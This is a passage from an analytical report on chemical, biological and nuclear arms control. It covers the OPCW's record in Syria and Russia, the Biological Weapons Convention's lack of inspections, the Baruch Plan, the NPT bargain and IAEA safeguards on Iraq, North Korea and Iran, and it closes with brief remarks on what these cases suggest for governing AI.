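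### Outsiders and offenders

The convention also restricts trade with states that stay outside it. Members may not send these states Schedule 1 chemicals and, since April 2000, may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Members may sell them Schedule 3 chemicals only if the buyer certifies a peaceful use. These restrictions are milder than the non-party measures behind TRIPS, since they leave most trade in chemicals unaffected.

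The convention had 193 members in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed. Egypt refuses to join while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Losing access to some industrial chemicals is evidently not enough to make a government join if it sees its security at stake.

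A member that breaks the rules can lose its vote and other privileges, but not its membership. The conference of members can also recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, or take a grave case to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and all of it has been destroyed, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. The last item was a rocket filled with sarin, which workers in Kentucky took apart in July 2023. Destruction finished 16 years after the original deadline, partly because burning nerve gas safely was slow and expensive. The United States and other countries paid part of Russia's costs. Japan is still digging up and destroying shells that its army abandoned in China. By January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared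 so far.

### Was it the taboo?

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price asks why people came to regard gas as worse than other weapons. Gas was not obviously crueller. About 2 percent of the American soldiers injured by gas in the First World War died, compared with about a quarter of those hit by other weapons. Submarines and bombers also caused outrage when they were new, but armed forces kept using them.

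Price attributes this to the unusual history of gas. Diplomats banned it in 1899, before any army had come to rely on it, and people already despised poison as a weapon of the treacherous. Between the wars, governments and newspapers taught the public to imagine gas raids wiping out whole cities. American chemical companies, which wanted protection from German competitors, added to the alarm by exaggerating what gas could do. Refusing to use gas became a mark of a civilised country, though European governments sometimes used it against people they considered uncivilised.

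Other scholars doubt that shame did much to prevent the use of chemical weapons. Wind can blow gas back at the troops who release it, masks stop most of it, and contaminated ground slows an advancing army. An enemy can also retaliate with gas. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of gassing German cities and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against using gas because they expected Germany to retaliate and ordinary bombs to be more effective.

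The record of use suggests that fear of retaliation mattered greatly. The Ethiopians, the Chinese troops gassed by Japan in the 1930s and 1940s, the Iranian infantry and the Kurds of Halabja could not reply in kind, and few of them had masks. A taboo alone would not have produced this pattern. But deterrence does not explain why the United States refrained from gassing Japanese soldiers in island caves in 1945, when Japan had little means of retaliating. In 1943, President Roosevelt had publicly ruled out using gas first, saying that civilised opinion had outlawed it. The taboo may also partly explain the weapon's low military value, since armies that expect never to use gas spend little on learning how.

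The taboo against chemical weapons was already strong in 1925, so it cannot explain why governments took another 68 years to agree to give up their stocks. By then the Cold War was over, the United States had shown in the Gulf War that it could win without gas, and Iraq had shown how easily a poorer state could acquire it. The strongest powers now stood to gain from a ban that would take chemical weapons away from everyone else.

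American compliance was also partly a selection effect, because Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing stock, with or without a treaty. Russia is a better test of the convention's influence. It ratified in 1997, during an economic crisis, and spent the next twenty years destroying the world's largest stock, about 40,000 tonnes, though foreign money helped.

### Why the industry wanted inspectors

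Chemical companies helped defeat the Geneva Protocol in the Senate in 1926. By the 1990s their main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was lobbying senators to approve a treaty that would send foreign inspectors into its members' plants.

The chemical industry supported the ban partly out of concern for its reputation. In 1984 a leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and Iraq had made its poison gas with ingredients bought from Western firms. The companies also expected some kind of control, and they could shape it by working with the negotiators for more than a decade. They organised trial inspections in their own plants and obtained rules to protect trade secrets.

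The restrictions on trade with outsiders gave them a further reason. If the United States did not ratify, the restrictions would apply to its companies, which the association estimated could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. Compliance was also cheap for most firms, which would only have to fill in forms. DuPont had likewise backed limits on CFCs out of commercial interest.

The chemical companies already supported the convention in September 1996, but the Clinton administration withdrew it from a scheduled Senate vote because it expected to lose. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, had come out against it. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, thought it would burden American business while rogue states cheated or stayed outside.

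By the next attempt, the convention was about to enter into force without the United States, which would have had no seat on the Executive Council and no Americans among the inspectors. The administration accepted 28 conditions and agreed to reorganise the foreign policy agencies, as Helms had long wanted, and Dole changed his mind. On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, so eight votes the other way would have defeated it. The industry's support probably mattered most as an answer to Helms, because it made it hard to argue that the treaty would ruin chemical companies.

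Congress weakened some of the treaty's inspection powers. One of the Senate's conditions bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Inspections of American industry were also slow to begin. More than two years after ratification, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999) contained only proposed rules for companies. Other governments could cite each of these steps when seeking their own exemptions.

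### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. The US government estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people and threatened to bomb Syria, which was not a member of the convention. Russia, Syria's ally, then negotiated a deal with the United States under which President Bashar al-Assad joined the convention and gave up his chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken the last of them out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war.

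Assad had not declared everything, and his forces went on using gas. They dropped chlorine from helicopters, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people. Early on, OPCW staff found traces of undeclared chemicals in samples, and the government kept changing its explanations. By March 2026 the OPCW had listed 26 discrepancies in Syria's declaration and resolved only seven. Inspectors could show that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find what was missing while Assad was in power. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025), Arias described this period as 11 years of obstruction.

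Politics made it even harder to establish who had used the gas. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its investigators have since reported on seven incidents, attributing six to Assad's air force and one to the Islamic State group. The latest report, published in January 2026, concerns a cylinder that a helicopter dropped on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

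In April 2021, nearly eight years after Ghouta, the conference of members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Syria was the first member to receive this penalty, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Akash Wasil points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) that Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the Security Council. The United States bombed an air base after Khan Shaykhun and, with Britain and France, struck three sites after another attack in 2018. Assad did not reveal what he had hidden, despite the strikes and the suspension.

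Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. They had more than 100 suspected sites to visit, besides the 26 that Assad had declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden bombs and rockets. Its Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, as the UN's disarmament chief confirmed in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*.

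Even a government willing to cooperate with inspectors can lose evidence. In January 2026, inspectors arrived at a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which they had asked Syria to leave in place. Syrian officials told them that the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

### Russia

Russia protected Assad on the Security Council, and it can also veto action against itself. In March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the bottle that had held it. In 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with an agent of the same family. The OPCW's laboratories identified the type of poison in both cases, but its experts had no mandate to say who had used it. Russia, which declared in 2017 that it had destroyed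 its chemical arsenal, denies responsibility for both.

The accusations from the war in Ukraine mostly concern tear gas. Police may use it, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare, because it can drive soldiers out of shelter into gunfire and because the other side may mistake it for something deadlier. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW has sent three missions there, which confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not determine who had used it. Each side has accused the other, and Arias reminded the members that the organisation's power to identify who used chemical weapons applies only to Syria unless they decide to extend it.

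Ukraine filled part of this gap in November 2026 with its own investigation, which concluded that Russia was using riot control agents at the front. The OPCW's staff confirmed that the method met their standards, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. In the same statement, Britain called for the OPCW to independently identify those responsible.

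Russia has faced consequences, mostly outside the convention's own procedures. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning. In 2024, the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions. Russia also lost its seat on the Executive Council in November 2023, when it failed to win enough votes. It still votes in the conference of members, and accusations from Ukraine have continued despite these measures.

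### How much of the norm is left

No government accused of using gas in these years has defended doing so. Assad denied it, and Russia does too. Finnemore and Sikkink would take the denials as a sign that the norm still exists, though denials are easy to make. Governments' conduct is firmer evidence: no member is known to have rebuilt an arsenal on the scale of the Cold War, and Syria's new rulers opened their sites when they wanted to restore relations with other countries.

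The norm has protected people much less when their attackers feel safe from punishment. Britain said in November 2026 that the norm was under greater pressure than at any time since governments signed the convention. There are also allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, which the OPCW cannot investigate on its own initiative.

The OPCW is under strain. In November 2025 China complained that members increasingly resort to votes instead of seeking consensus, as China Daily (2025) reported. Members did agree on the budget for 2026 and 2027 without a vote, for the first time since 2018, according to Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025). But they have been slow to pay, and in October 2026 the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the OPCW might have to cut core activities, including its work in Syria. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security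 Is National Security* names the United States as the main late payer.

### The germ weapons treaty

People find germ weapons at least as repellent as gas, and the Geneva Protocol condemned both in the same sentence, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975 and now has almost 190 members. Like the chemical weapons ban, it defines what is forbidden by purpose. Members may not develop, make or keep biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council.

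Governments left out inspections because the Soviet Union would not accept them and the United States did not think it needed them. President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in 1969. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle, and the country had little use for them because it had a large nuclear arsenal.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Around the time it ratified the treaty, it set up a network of civilian-looking institutes called Biopreparat, which helped expand its germ weapons programme into the largest in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and American officials who suspected otherwise had no right to inspect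 the site. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the programme remained secret until defectors exposed it. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, fled to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to declared sites. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the country's defensive research and its companies' secrets. Drug and biotechnology firms had warned against intrusive visits, so industry influence worked against the protocol, whereas in 1997 it had favored the chemical weapons treaty. A microbe strain or a production method can be a company's most valuable property, and an inspector could take a sample of a strain on a swab. American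 firms also had less to lose if the protocol failed, because no treaty was about to cut them off from foreign customers.

Members resumed discussing verification in 2022 but have not agreed on a system. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system.

Comparing the two treaties does not isolate the effect of inspections, because chemical weapons are also easier to detect than biological ones. An army needs gas by the tonne, and the factories and bunkers are hard to hide, whereas a few vials of bacteria can be grown into a weapons stock within weeks in equipment that also makes vaccines. Inspectors might have failed to expose the Soviet biological programme even if the treaty had provided for them. Still, British and American experts were allowed to visit four Biopreparat institutes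 in January 1991. Pasechnik had told them where to go, and despite their hosts' evasions they saw enough to conclude that the work was for weapons.

The Soviet government responded to moral condemnation by hiding its programme and continuing it. Inspections did not stop Assad either, but they produced a list of what he had failed to explain, which his successors and the OPCW are now working through.

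A treaty without inspections also gives an honest state no way to prove its honesty. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, believed for years that the Americans had kept a secret programme, and he saw his work as a response to it. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American facilities and found no programme there.

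## Nuclear material controls and their unequal bargain

A state can let inspectors count its uranium and plutonium as evidence that it is not building nuclear weapons. About 180 states have agreed to this. The five that tested a bomb before 1967 are not required to, and most of the governments that accepted the arrangement knew it was unequal.

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations, and to about 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a chemical plant can separate it from the used fuel. Both kinds of plant are expensive and hard to build, so controlling these materials is the best way to stop a weapons programme.

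### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a committee under the American official Dean Acheson asked a group of experts how the world could control atomic energy. The group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspecting national plants would not be enough. Its plan gave a UN authority ownership of all uranium and every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness than punishment, and so depended on Soviet cooperation.

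President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch's changes made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, which no state could veto. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources as a first step, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then withdraw.

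Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, so the United States would disarm first. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended the plan's chances.

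Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors, who might find targets for an attack. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. Many of them expected their monopoly to last for years, because they thought Soviet industry was backward and short of good uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

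The plan also faced the trade-off between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that the plan asked it to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

This failure is good evidence that states can agree on the final goal and still fail because none of them will take the first risky step. But it is a single case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so it does not prove that states could never share control of a dangerous technology.

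### The exchange

For several years the United States tried to keep its nuclear knowledge secret instead. In the 1950s both superpowers gave up secrecy and began sharing reactors and training with their allies. They then created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, to check that countries receiving help did not use it for weapons. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) summarises research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller on this change.

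Meanwhile Britain, France and China tested nuclear weapons of their own. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, began calling at the UN for an agreement to stop the spread of these weapons. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which took effect in 1970 after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other countries had ratified it.

The treaty divides its members into two classes. *The Nuclear Club* describes how the treaty closed the group of recognised nuclear powers to new entrants as of 1 January 1967. The group consisted of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, although France and China did not join the treaty until 1992. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology,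 and suppliers promise to share it. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The states without weapons took on specific, immediate duties that were open to inspection, while the disarmament promise had no deadline and no inspectors. American and Russian arsenals have shrunk a great deal since the 1980s, but nine countries still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

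As in Baruch's plan, the side without bombs had to move first. Most countries accepted these terms anyway. Many didn't want a bomb and gained from knowing that their neighbours would not build one, but others needed more persuasion.

### A cartel with willing customers

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty held because the two superpowers worked together, like firms in a cartel, to keep other states out of the nuclear market. The superpowers had learned from experience that new nuclear powers disrupted their alliances. But they could coerce only a few states, so they needed a bargain that most other states would keep voluntarily.

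Suppose that 20 countries might build a bomb, that coercing each one would cost the superpowers 10 units, and that stopping all of them is worth 60. Coercing all 20 would cost 200, so the superpowers would not try. If an offer of technology and security satisfied 16 of them, coercing the remaining four would cost 40. Enforcement would then be worthwhile if the offer itself cost less than 20.

The United States persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan to forgo nuclear weapons in large part by promising to defend them, if necessary with its own. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. It would not agree to a treaty while the United States was considering a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles, and serious progress began after the Americans dropped the idea.

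The superpowers also controlled the fuel. In the 1960s the United States was almost the only exporter of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet Union took back the used fuel from its allies' reactors, including the plutonium it contained. A country that relied on power stations supplied on these terms risked its electricity supply if it started a weapons programme. Bell and colleagues (2023) list leverage over civilian nuclear energy among the main tools of American policy, along with military and economic power.

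South Korea came under this pressure in 1975, when it was planning to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. American officials warned that it could lose American reactor technology and loans, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. It also depended on American troops for its defence, which made it hard to refuse.

The superpowers cooperated on nonproliferation even when they were rivals elsewhere. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and joint pressure stopped it. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes shared intelligence and regular meetings on proliferation, so frequent that other countries complained of "superpower collusion". Despite this pressure, South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991.

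Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. In a review for ISSF, an international security forum, Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight than Coe and Vaynman do to Soviet worries about West Germany and to the two powers' growing ability to destroy each other. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the treaty's making, rejects explanations based on superpower dominance and emphasizes the many countries, large and small, that took part. Ireland's role supports that view, but a small country could only propose the treaty. The South Korean case suggests that a great power was needed to keep reluctant states in it.

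The statistical studies differ on the size of the treaty's effect, but Coe and Vaynman conclude that the superpowers' enforcement substantially reduced proliferation.

### Counting kilograms

The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material with which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also sets goals for how soon its inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing, with shorter times for material that a state could turn into a weapon faster.

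| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Inspectors check the material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The operator of a plant records everything that enters and leaves, and at set times measures what is there. The difference between the records and the measurement is the material unaccounted for:

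material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If it finds 117 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. The missing plutonium may be stuck in pipes, the measurements may be wrong, or someone may have stolen it.

Measurement error limits what this method can detect. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg a year and the standard error of its balance is 1 percent, or 8 kg. To keep false alarms down to one year in twenty, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 13 kg, which would leave them only about a 26 percent chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg, enough for one bomb. If the plant handled a tenth as much with the same percentage error, they would almost certainly notice the same loss.

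This problem occurred at a plant in Tokai, Japan, that had been separating plutonium since 1977. In 2003 officials reported that about 200 kg of plutonium was missing from the plant's records. They reduced the figure to 59 kg after recalculating, and nobody found signs of theft. Inspectors therefore supplement accounting with cameras, seals on containers and unannounced visits.

In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the previous year and checked more than 1,400 sites, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. The material under safeguards came to about 250,000 significant quantities.

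### What Iraq hid

Like routine inspections of chemical plants, material accounting covers only what a state has declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large weapons programme with several methods of enriching uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings they had not been visiting.

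In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and the factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on a site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles left by enrichment, which are hard to remove. In 2003 they found traces of enriched uranium in an Iranian workshop that had recently been renovated.

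More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but the NPT does not require it. Brazil has refused further inspections until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. Without the protocol, inspectors can confirm that declared material is still in peaceful use, but they have much less basis for concluding that there is no undeclared material.

### Three routes to guarding the material

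Safeguards are meant to catch governments that divert nuclear material to weapons. States have dealt separately with thieves and terrorist groups, through treaties, binding Security Council resolutions and informal agreements.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980. It requires states to guard material in international transport and to treat its theft as a crime. The level of protection depends on the amount, and the strictest level starts at 2 kg of plutonium. In 2005 the parties agreed on an amendment that extended the guarding requirement to domestic storage and use, and also covered the sabotage of nuclear plants. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties and took effect only in 2016, after a series of summits at which President Obama had pressed leaders to ratify it.

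The convention provides no inspectors. The IAEA's more detailed recommendations on guards, fences and alarms are voluntary, but the United States has made them binding without a new treaty by writing them into its supply agreements. A country that wants American reactors or fuel must agree to follow them.

Security Council Resolution 1540 was much faster. In early 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That April the Council unanimously ordered every UN member to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups, and to guard and account for the materials. The order also bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT. India objected that the Council was legislating for the whole world.

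Moving this quickly left gaps. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" measures without defining them, and a committee collects reports from governments but cannot inspect or penalise them. A poor country with no nuclear industry has little reason to give the work priority. The Council imposed a legal duty on every country in a single vote, but it could not supply the officials and border controls needed to carry it out.

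Countries that export nuclear technology set up informal controls after India's nuclear test in May 1974. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Seven exporters, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on a list of items they would sell only under safeguards. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers.

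The group has no treaty, and each government carries out the rules through its own export laws. This let France take part while it was still outside the NPT. The rules also bind countries that had no say in them, because those countries need suppliers. But the members can make exceptions by consensus. In 2008 the United States persuaded them to exempt India, a large NPT holdout that had first tested a bomb 34 years earlier and tested more in 1998. India offered to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, and it gained access to nuclear trade without giving up its weapons.

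### Survival, terrorism and privilege

Baruch opened his 1946 speech by offering "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). People believed him because they had just lived through a world war and atomic scientists were warning of a worse one. Zaidi and Dafoe think this mood explains why governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive. But the United States and the Soviet Union could both use the same language. Gromyko's plan called breaking the ban a crime against humanity, and each side hoped to blame the other when the talks failed. Fear for humanity's survival put the subject on the agenda but did not settle which side should disarm first.

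Governments agreed more easily on controls aimed at terrorists, because none wanted to defend a right of terrorists to obtain uranium. After the attacks of September 2001, this focus on terrorism helped Resolution 1540 pass without a vote against it. It also suited the nuclear powers, because it presented the danger as theft by outsiders and left their own arsenals alone. It did less to make governments act at home, as the eleven-year wait for the physical protection amendment to take effect suggests.

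Critics of the NPT say it gives an unfair privilege to the states it allows to keep nuclear weapons. Indian officials called the system "nuclear apartheid" after India's 1998 nuclear tests. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members. More than 70 states have joined it, which reaches the third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink give as the tipping point for a norm. But none of those members has nuclear weapons, so no critical state has accepted the norm.

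The complaint still matters because it gives states a respectable reason to refuse more duties. China and Russia, two of the states that the treaty privileges, joined Iran in June 2026 in defending every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Tests on the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

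A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice, so a state can acquire technology as a member and use it for weapons after leaving.

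Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but enforcement failed. Bombing the plants would have risked a war within artillery range of Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The Security Council imposed heavy sanctions from 2006 to 2017, with Russian and Chinese votes, but North Korea accepted the poverty and kept its bombs. In March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

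### Iran and the missing uranium

Iran remains a member, but inspectors have lost track of its most dangerous material. In 2006, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council after it failed to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared work, and the Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and accepted close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded its limits, as KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites* recounts.

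By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, containing about 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants within a day, and the United States later joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites.

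A second war began in February 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum providing for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but within days the two governments disagreed about whether inspectors could return. The same month, the IAEA's board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand full information about the uranium (Anews, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026).

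On 9 September 2026 the board again reported Iran to the Security Council, this time by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Both countries can veto any penalty, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely. In 2006, by contrast, the Council agreed on sanctions.

In November, Grossi said he could not tell where the uranium was or what had happened to it, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power station. The agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول* reported, citing a confidential document.

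Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would have no access until the war had ended for good and Iran's other conditions were met. He suggested the real purpose of visiting the damaged sites was to find out how well American weapons had worked. This may be an excuse, but it is also the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, and recent bombing makes it more believable. Grossi replied that the technical work should not have to wait for a political agreement. He also said that leaving the NPT, as some Iranians want, would be unwise.

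The air strikes damaged Iran's plants but also led to the loss of inspections, the best source of information about its uranium. Other governments may also have concluded that accepting safeguards does not protect a nuclear site from attack. Supporters of the strikes can argue that Iran was already breaking its obligations and that a finding by the board would not have stopped it. Without inspections, neither side can show how close Iran is to a bomb.

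### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the talks failed over a proposed conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied.

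The 2026 NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May, the third in a row to fail. The last draft said Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping that sentence, while Iran rejected it and complained that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its plants had been removed (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to the members and called the outcome disastrous for the treaty regime.

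Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the narrower lesson that future conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them, because all three broke down over one. But the drafters had also removed difficult passages on other subjects before the 2026 conference ended. Geo News reported that the text no longer expressed concern about North Korea's programme or called directly on the United States and Russia to replace New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February.

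The failure changed nobody's legal duties, and inspectors continued their work in other countries. Rivalry among the nuclear powers is probably the more serious threat. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race among the United States, China and Russia, and argues that competition is eroding the cooperation the regime was built on.

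### Conditions that the nuclear case supports

The two leading powers' shared interest mattered most. The Baruch Plan failed when each thought it would be safer with its own bombs, and the NPT succeeded when both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Enforcement has also weakened as their interests have diverged, first over North Korea and then over Iran. But the NPT required much less of the two powers than the Baruch Plan would have, so it is strong evidence that rivals can jointly restrain third countries but weak evidence that they will restrain themselves.

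Holdouts and violators lost fuel, technology or protection. These penalties worked best on countries that depended on a superpower. They failed against North Korea, which was willing to endure them, and against India, which other countries valued enough to drop the penalties. Israel and Pakistan also kept their bombs while remaining partners of the United States.

A clear definition and a way to check compliance made nuclear material controls possible. A kilogram of plutonium is the same in every country, and inspectors can measure it without learning how a government makes its decisions. Even so, inspectors needed wider powers after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, and they still depend on the inspected state to let them in.

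Moral framing had the least independent effect. It won agreement when it suited the nuclear powers, as with terrorism, but little agreement when it was directed against them.

Zaidi and Dafoe point to a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that may limit how far the superpowers' example applies. Once a state can retaliate after any nuclear attack, further weapons add little to its security, so two rivals can safely stop competing and police everyone else. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

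## Survey evidence on moral framing and public support

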